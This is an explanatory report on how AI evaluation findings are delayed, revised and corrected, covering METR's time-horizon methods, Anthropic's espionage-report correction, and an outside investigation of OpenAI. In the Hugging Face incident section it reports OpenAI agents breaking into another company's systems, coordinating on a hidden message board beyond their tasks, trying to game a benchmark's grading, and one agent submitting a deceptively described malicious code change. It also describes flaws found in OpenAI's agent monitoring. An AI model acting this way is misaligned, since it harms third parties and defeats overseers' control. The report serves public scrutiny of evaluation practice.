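Government testers can delay or withhold findings too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 ways around the safeguards of several AI systems during a two-day exercise run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said publishing such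 studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST declined to comment.

AISI is also part of a government. It shared its December findings with the prime minister before publishing them, TRT Haber reported, and he called for a clear line on human control of AI the day before they came out. An AI safety summit at Buckingham Palace was due that Friday. The politics may not have affected the publication date, since GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for only two weeks and a government would want warning of such a result. But outsiders can't check whether they did, or why Google waited until April 16.

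## Findings changed after publication

Even a report published on release day may be revised later. On February 20, 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. On March 3 it lowered the figure to about 12 hours after finding a mistake in its calculation. The model and its test results had not changed.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a wrong claim about the speed of a cyberattack and corrected it the next day. News outlets had already repeated the claim, and at least two of their stories still had the old wording nine months later.

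### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first has to establish how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For the other tasks, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR then fits its curve to the model's passes and fails. METR (2026) gave the formula for the curve in a post on its modelling choices. In a slightly simpler form, it is:

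$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. METR's software finds the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty versions of one problem don't dominate the result. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws a random sample of the families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve each time.

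The result measures how difficult the tasks are, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

### Why a few long tasks can move the figure so far

Suppose, for example, that a model passes 80 per cent of its attempts at one-hour tasks. The only other tasks in the suite are ten that take a person 16 hours, and the model attempts each of those once. METR's formula has two adjustable numbers, so the curve can match both success rates exactly.

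| 16-hour tasks passed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 8.5 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 50 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 1,250 hours |

Raising the number of passes from five to six triples the result. In METR's formula, the odds of success equal (*h*/*t*)^β. At one hour the odds are 4 to 1, so *h*^β is 4. At 16 hours, with six passes, they are 1.5 to 1, so (*h*/16)^β is 1.5. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^β = 2.67, which makes β about 0.354 and *h* about 50 hours. The success rate drops by only 20 points over a 16-fold increase in task length, so the curve reaches 50 per cent only well past the longest task.

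METR has more tasks than this, and its real figures vary less. But none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, and few come close. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 passed four of them in all six attempts and another ten at least once. METR had measured human times for only five of the 19, and the other times were estimates. Because METR had so little data on long tasks, its 95 per cent interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The same lack of data contributed to the very wide range of figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR also had to decide how to count cheating.

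METR's March post gives an example of a few tasks changing a result. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on them. When METR recalculated the horizons without these tasks, most models' results moved by 5 to 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half of its attempts at each of four of these tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three of the four and 86 per cent at the other. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this type of task. But it also considers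 it reasonable to leave the public tasks out of the calculation, so an estimate of either 12 hours or 7 hours is defensible.

Easy tasks can also distort the figure. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the model's occasional failures on those tasks had been flattening the whole curve.

### The new task suite of January 2026

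On January 29, 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original measurements with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Cotra's lower count may leave out tasks of exactly eight hours. METR also switched to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

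The changes moved some models far more than others:

| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

METR's old figure for Opus 4.5, published in December, was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its figure for GPT-5 changed much more, from about 2 hours 15 minutes on the day of the model's release to more than three and a half hours.

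METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. It doesn't claim that all the old figures were mistakes, but it did remove or rewrite some tasks because their instructions were confusing, models could easily cheat on them or the scoring was faulty.

Because METR changed the tasks and the software together, it also ran five models on the old tasks with both sets of software. Opus 4.5's result fell from 289 minutes with the old software to 270 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that most of the changes came from the tasks and from random variation, and relatively little from the software. The new software alone would have lowered Opus 4.5's result, so it can't explain the rise to 320 minutes.

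The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from about 21 hours to 12, mainly because the new suite has more long tasks. This drop matters more than the 31-minute rise in the estimate. A week before the new suite came out, one of the time-horizon method's main developers warned readers in a METR (2026) post against overstating its precision, and couldn't tell whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5. The old and new estimates are both well inside that range.

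The revision had a bigger effect on the trend. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of how long the frontier time horizon took to double fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for older models had gone down and those for newer models had gone up. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but that calculation used the old values for the oldest models, which METR had not retested. METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

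METR kept the old results on its website next to the new ones and published the data for both. A journalist who finds 289 minutes in an article from December and 320 in one from February can therefore work out why the figures differ. Anyone who combines the two versions in a single chart could mistake differences caused by the new method for progress in AI.

### The correction of March 3

The March revision, by contrast, corrected a mistake METR had made. Its software was supposed to find the curve that best matched the results, but it also penalized steep curves. Statisticians often use such penalties, a technique called regularization, to stop a model from following noise too closely. Here, the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

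The mistaken penalty made the curve shallower. For a strong model, a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50 per cent, so the estimated horizon was too long. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by about 17 per cent, from 14.5 hours to 12. The penalty had tended to make weaker models' horizons too short, but the effect was smaller.

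The dated entry in METR's update log reads, in full, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It does not give the size or direction of the change. METR published those on March 20 in its post on modelling choices, along with the formulas and a comparison of old and new values for every model. Until then, someone who checked only the log could not have known whether the mistake was large enough to matter.

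Cotra made the change easier to follow in her essay. She used the 12-hour figure in the text and gave the earlier 14.5-hour figure in a footnote, with the dates of both figures and the reason for the change.

METR used the March post to look for other weaknesses too. Most of the reasonable alternatives it tried lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models:

- Other ways of fitting the curve reduced them by up to 35 per cent.
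- Capping every task at eight hours, in case the longest estimates were too high, reduced them by 10 to 15 per cent.
- A rough adjustment for errors in the human times reduced Opus 4.6's by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR considered this estimate very uncertain.

These reductions overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. METR found that reasonable choices generally kept the results inside the published intervals, and still considered task selection the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the alternatives lower the estimate, which is a reason to suspect that even the corrected 12 hours is too high.

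In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do most of the tasks. On May 8, METR added a warning to its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, which changes how people should read those measurements even though the figures themselves stay the same.

### Anthropic's espionage report

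On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work and called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

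When first published, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) claimed that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic added a dated note at the foot of the announcement, correcting the wording to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

The two phrases look similar but describe very different speeds. At thousands per second, 3,000 requests would take about a second, while at two or three per second they would take about twenty minutes. Anthropic still kept the rest of the sentence, which describes a speed that human hackers could not match. A person typing could not match even the corrected speed, but ordinary scanning software can, so the corrected figure is much weaker evidence of something new.

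The mistake was probably only in the announcement. Anthropic's full report, which has the same title, describes thousands of requests at "multiple operations per second" and has no correction note. Whoever wrote the announcement may have merged the number of requests with the rate. Anthropic could also have changed the full report without noting it, but there is no evidence that it did.

The correction spread unevenly across three early news stories. Fortune (2025) had the new wording in its November 14 story, either because it updated the text or because it copied the announcement after the edit. Abdullahi (2025), writing for TechRepublic on the same day, quoted Anthropic as claiming "thousands of requests per second". On August 22, 2026, the quotation was still there, with no correction in the text. SecurityWeek also still had the old speed in late August. It stated as fact that Claude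 could make thousands of requests per second, so a reader wouldn't know that the number came from Anthropic.

Three stories are too few to measure how often the press missed the correction. The two outlets with the old wording had copied it from Anthropic, so the original error wasn't theirs. Anthropic's note doesn't say whether the company contacted any outlets that had quoted it.

Other errors began in the press. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that Anthropic had described breaches of at least 30 organisations, when it had described about 30 attempts, only a few of which succeeded.

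### Criticism of the evidence

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which drew a more serious complaint from outside researchers than the speed did. These indicators are traces of a cyberattack, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers, and investigators usually publish them when they report on an attack. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use them to find out whether the same group has attacked them.

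Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and described standard techniques that existing tools could already detect. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Others doubted Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that the senator was being manipulated by people who wanted regulations to favour them. LeCun wasn't a neutral critic either, because Meta competed with Anthropic.

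Many of the doubts were about how autonomous the attack had been, as in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack. But she pointed out that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results had been.

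Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in response to the first complaint that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. Private sharing is a reasonable way to warn likely targets without telling the attackers what investigators know about them. It doesn't help an organisation that didn't receive the indicators, or a researcher who wants to check Anthropic's account.

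Publishing the indicators wouldn't have answered Easterly, though. They could help show that an attack took place and who else it affected, but not whether AI did 80 per cent of the work or 40. Only Anthropic's detailed records of what the attackers asked for and what Claude did could show that. Some of those records would also help other attackers, so giving an outside investigator confidential access would be better than publishing them in full.

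Klein also described the attack to CyberScoop more modestly than the announcement had. People did what he called the hardest part, building the system that controlled Claude, and they reviewed Claude's work between stages. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic," he said. Anthropic thought the job would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Both of Anthropic's documents mention human decisions and Claude's tendency to invent results, so Klein wasn't contradicting them. But his explanation could have helped readers who had seen only the claim about "substantial human intervention", and Anthropic's correction note doesn't mention it.

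### A rescored benchmark and some change logs

A revision can also change which company comes first. When the ARC Prize Foundation published its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best score by an AI model was 0.37 per cent, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision of the foundation's paper, the best score was 0.50 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A headline that put Google in the lead would have been out of date within weeks. The main conclusion did not change, because people can solve all of the benchmark's environments and either score leaves AI models far behind them.

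Developers also revise system cards. A list of corrections at the front, like the one in Anthropic's revised card for Claude Opus 4, helps returning readers, since few would compare more than a hundred pages line by line. But such a list covers only what the developer decided to change, and Anthropic's leaves out Apollo Research's retest.

A developer can change a document while someone is reviewing it. METR (2026) received two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. It published a separate review of each, with an appendix on how the reviews differed, and recommended the review of the original. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible, though it found several weak points in the reasoning. If METR had published only the later review, readers couldn't have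 told which problems Anthropic had fixed after hearing from METR.

### What a good correction notice contains

How much a changed number should affect a reader's trust depends on why it changed. METR's March revision and Anthropic's edit both corrected errors, so nobody should still use the old figures. When the method changes, the old figure may still be a fair result under the old rules, but readers shouldn't compare it directly with a new one. New data can change a finding even if the earlier work was sound, as when Apollo tested the released version of Opus 4 after testing an early checkpoint. METR's January update combined new tasks, new software and repairs to faulty tasks, so it needed a longer explanation than any one of these changes would have needed alone. For ARC-AGI-3, a reader can't tell from the two scores alone which kind of revision took place.

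A silent edit, a change that the publisher doesn't disclose, can do harm even when the new text is more accurate. If Anthropic had corrected the attack's speed in its announcement without adding a note, anyone comparing the announcement with TechRepublic's story would have concluded that Abdullahi had misquoted the company. Silent edits are also hard to count, because outsiders find them only if somebody saved the earlier version.

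A useful notice gives the date, the old and new wording or figures, and the cause, so that readers can judge whether the same problem affects other results. It also states whether any conclusion has changed. Anthropic's note gives the date and both wordings but not the cause, and it's at the bottom of a long page. METR's log entry gives the cause but leaves out the figures. METR's March 20 post has nearly everything but is far too technical for most people who had seen the 14.5-hour figure. For those readers, one more sentence in the log with the old and new values for Opus 4.6 would have been enough.

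The earlier version should also stay available, as METR's original time horizons have. When a developer had the right to review an evaluator's report, the publisher should state in the notice who asked for the change, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the correction came from the evaluator or the developer. The publisher also needs to tell the people who repeated the original claim, since most of their readers will never see the notice.

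## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI didn't conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI reached this conclusion when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

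A developer can usually choose when the public hears about its model's misbehaviour. In this case the victim announced the attack before OpenAI did, and the press was first to report some incidents at other companies. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on July 21 and later added dated updates. On July 29 it named the outsiders who were helping as the security company CrowdStrike and the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board.

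The full reports came out on August 26, eight days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's was 91, according to Fortune (2026).

### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation for its own report. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement didn't cover checking its claims, so they didn't dispute it point by point. But their findings changed the understanding of the incident that the public had in July.

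METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that OpenAI had been running. METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark would grade them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected a second check to catch them cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check.

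OpenAI had also said the models had no malicious intent, and Fortune wrote that "the AI didn't know it was hacking". METR and Redwood found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description, which the investigators called "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". OpenAI may have been describing the agents' overall goal, which was to pass a test, but the July coverage made their actions seem milder than the investigation found them to be.

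The outside evidence supports OpenAI's account of which models took part. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal research model was mainly responsible. METR and Redwood attributed about 95 per cent of the agents to that model and about 5 per cent to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI had also said by mid-August that Astra wasn't involved. The outside findings fit that statement for the attack on Hugging Face, though the investigators couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models. They didn't examine the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13.

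OpenAI itself disclosed the worst news about its management, which was that it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this from the company's own document, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company traced the behaviour back to May. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate either point, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how much it overlooked.

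### Six days inside the company

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked with them as a contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from July 29 to 31. OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6 to clear up how it had assembled the data, and for August 15 and 16 to fill the gaps they had pointed out.

Without those extra visits, the investigators would have studied mainly agents that OpenAI already associated with the break-in. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, the records of what an agent did and reasoned, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test the new set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action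 that had produced each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity, although most transcripts had small parts missing.

OpenAI let the investigators read the agents' reasoning and speak in some depth with nine of its researchers. But they couldn't run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had deactivated it and ended access for its own researchers too. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset.

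The investigators also had far more material than they could read in their six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, 1,300 of them would take one person reading 250 words a minute more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

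METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, though it had itself taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it summarised the harmful change to Hugging Face's code, it failed to make clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, wrote that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR and Redwood never caught Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The evidence for the broad outline, such as the size of the message board, is therefore stronger than for any single anecdote that nobody checked by hand.

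### Questions the investigators couldn't ask

METR had already published its view of what an investigation after such an incident should cover, including the agents' reasoning, whether they had tried to deceive people, what in their training had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

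The July 29 agreement had seven questions, six of which closely matched ones on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was reasonable, because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The answer also suits OpenAI by putting part of the blame on the test.

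The agreement excluded the incident's causes in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and remedies. It also excluded whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. OpenAI set the study period as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The end date makes sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, which cut off the agents' access that day, but it left out almost a week of the attack on OpenAI.

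Readers therefore can't use the outside report to verify OpenAI's more reassuring claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR and Redwood thought the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this.

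OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. But the investigators could state on the first page whether OpenAI had made any important cut without agreeing to wording that disclosed it. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. One of those redactions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

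OpenAI's comments covered more than confidentiality, and the investigators made changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. METR had reported no change of tone in its review of Sol two months earlier. In an unusually frank disclosure, the investigators also said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions, but they probably sometimes chose gentler wording when they could have been harsher.

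Members of Congress wanted more information. In a letter of September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting and research that suggested OpenAI might have limited the audit, and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Representative Casar had asked for the logs in August. OpenAI referred him to its own publications and to METR and Redwood's work, and his office called the response insufficient because it didn't include the logs. The outside report isn't a full substitute for the logs, since OpenAI decided which records the investigators saw and how much they could quote. But as with Anthropic's records of the espionage campaign, there's a good case for showing the logs to an investigator and not to everyone.

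### The separate review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood were also reviewing how OpenAI monitors its agents for misbehaviour, as a pilot for embedded evaluation. The review ran from July 21 to August 11, overlapping with the first two visits of the incident investigation. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could use OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, who worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

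They found several vulnerabilities. The public learned of them on October 22, under stricter terms than for the incident report:

| | Incident investigation | Monitoring review |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | 3 | 2 |
| End of work at OpenAI | August 16 | August 11 |
| Publication | August 26 | October 22 |
| Days between the two | 10 | 72 |
| What the public received | 91-page report | Broad summary of a 61-page report |
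| Could the evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, at least in general terms | Not independently |

The disclosure rights in the last row matter more than the page counts. In August, the investigators could warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important, but for the monitoring review they had no independent right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings, but outsiders can't tell whether those redactions would change their view of the system. The evaluators had accepted these terms. They said the pilot wasn't meant to give the public full transparency about OpenAI's monitoring, as UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reported, citing CNBC, and they expected future evaluations to be more open.

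Security is a strong argument for both the short summary and some of the delay. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. They had examined the system as it stood on or before July 21, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so their findings may not describe OpenAI's system by October.

The timing still left readers at a disadvantage. On August 26, OpenAI listed more monitoring of its models' reasoning among its remedies for the Hugging Face incident. Two outsiders had finished a three-week examination of its monitoring 15 days earlier, but readers could not see even a summary of their findings until eight weeks after OpenAI's promise. By then, Astra's release had been under way for seven weeks.

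### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Between the August and October reports, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

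OpenAI says it fired all three for mishandling sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, published in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company cited a thorough investigation and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's report on KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

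The researchers deny this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, and denied ever sharing any. The three wrote in their joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before passing it on, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

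Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that its IT staff never removed it after she asked them to.

A Wall Street Journal report in late October, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gave more detail. OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. The company dismissed them a week later. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had used "unsanctioned channels".

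Disappearing messages could be used to hide a leak, but people also commonly use them to keep private conversations from being read later, so the setting alone doesn't establish what anyone sent. Korbak's role doesn't rule out a violation, because an employee permitted to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to share or which channel to use.

OpenAI hasn't published its investigation or identified the information it says the three mishandled. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had told the researchers about the further breach mentioned in its statement. METR declined to comment. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the rules allowed, what the three shared and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from others. No one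 has published evidence that OpenAI dismissed them over the Hugging Face findings.

### How the dispute could affect outside evaluations

The August investigation shows how much an evaluator can depend on conversations with staff, because the transcripts would have revealed little of what METR and Redwood learned from OpenAI's researchers. One researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed instructions from other agents. Several researchers said that OpenAI's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Another researcher helped examine millions of entries that weren't in the investigators' dataset.

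If employees don't know which conversation or file got a colleague fired, they have to guess what they are allowed to share. Their safest response is to answer only the exact question, mention nothing informally and send everything through a lawyer. Their answers might all be true, but the evaluator would be less likely to hear that a dataset was incomplete or that a similar incident had happened before, and might not realise that anything was missing.

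This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because the remaining staff may not know the facts either. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak. They may know this from friends inside the company, but they are also parties to the dispute. Nobody has published independent evidence that staff have told evaluators less.

In OpenAI's defence, a company that can't enforce its confidentiality rules may give outsiders less access. Punishing a real leak could therefore help keep evaluations going, provided employees understand what they are still free to discuss. In their letter, the three asked for "well-defined internal procedures" for working with outside experts. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with evaluators.

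The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI reached agreements with outside evaluators in November, so it hasn't given up outside assessment. It is much harder to find out whether its staff speak to outside evaluators as freely as they did in August.

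## METR's assessment inside Anthropic, and the new terms for outside evaluators

On August 12, 2026, while METR was still investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, some of its staff began an eleven-week study at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. AI that helps to build better AI could bring dangerous abilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. The study ended on October 29, and a week later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

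### What METR could see

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the study and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mainly for analysing data.

Anthropic gave METR much more access than METR had received for its reports on single models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared: benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on how efficiently it trains models, measures of computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, and figures on how much code people were producing and how much the company was spending on running AI agents. METR also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it believed were best informed about measuring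 the speed-up.

Anthropic still withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews. It also redacted the detailed description of the data, so the list that thezvi quotes is METR's summary of it.

The scores for unreleased models were probably the hardest for outsiders to produce themselves, because nobody outside Anthropic could have tested those models without its permission. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

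### The estimate of twice the earlier pace

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had already published lower figures. thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5 in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed.

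The choice of method mattered more. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores could be the better guide to real progress.

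METR's overall conclusion is less precise than the 1.9 figure. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they disagreed, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also limited the claim to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a checkable result. Much valuable work isn't like that, and METR was less sure how far the acceleration extends to it.

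### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny puts the share at perhaps 80 per cent and notes that METR was substantially uncertain about this judgement. METR confidently ruled out one alternative, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute (the computing power used to build a model) faster than before. It thought that in late 2025 causes other than AI had probably played a large part.

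The 80 per cent figure is AI's share of the acceleration, not its share of the research. If the pace is exactly twice the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. The true effect may be larger, because AI was already giving researchers some help before October 2025.

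Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with a doubling, though METR found them hard to interpret. In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. The company's overall progress clearly hadn't become 12 times as fast. Employees may have overestimated how much the model helped, or the work that AI can't speed up may have limited overall progress. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them rather than doing important research by itself, but that there were signs of this changing soon.

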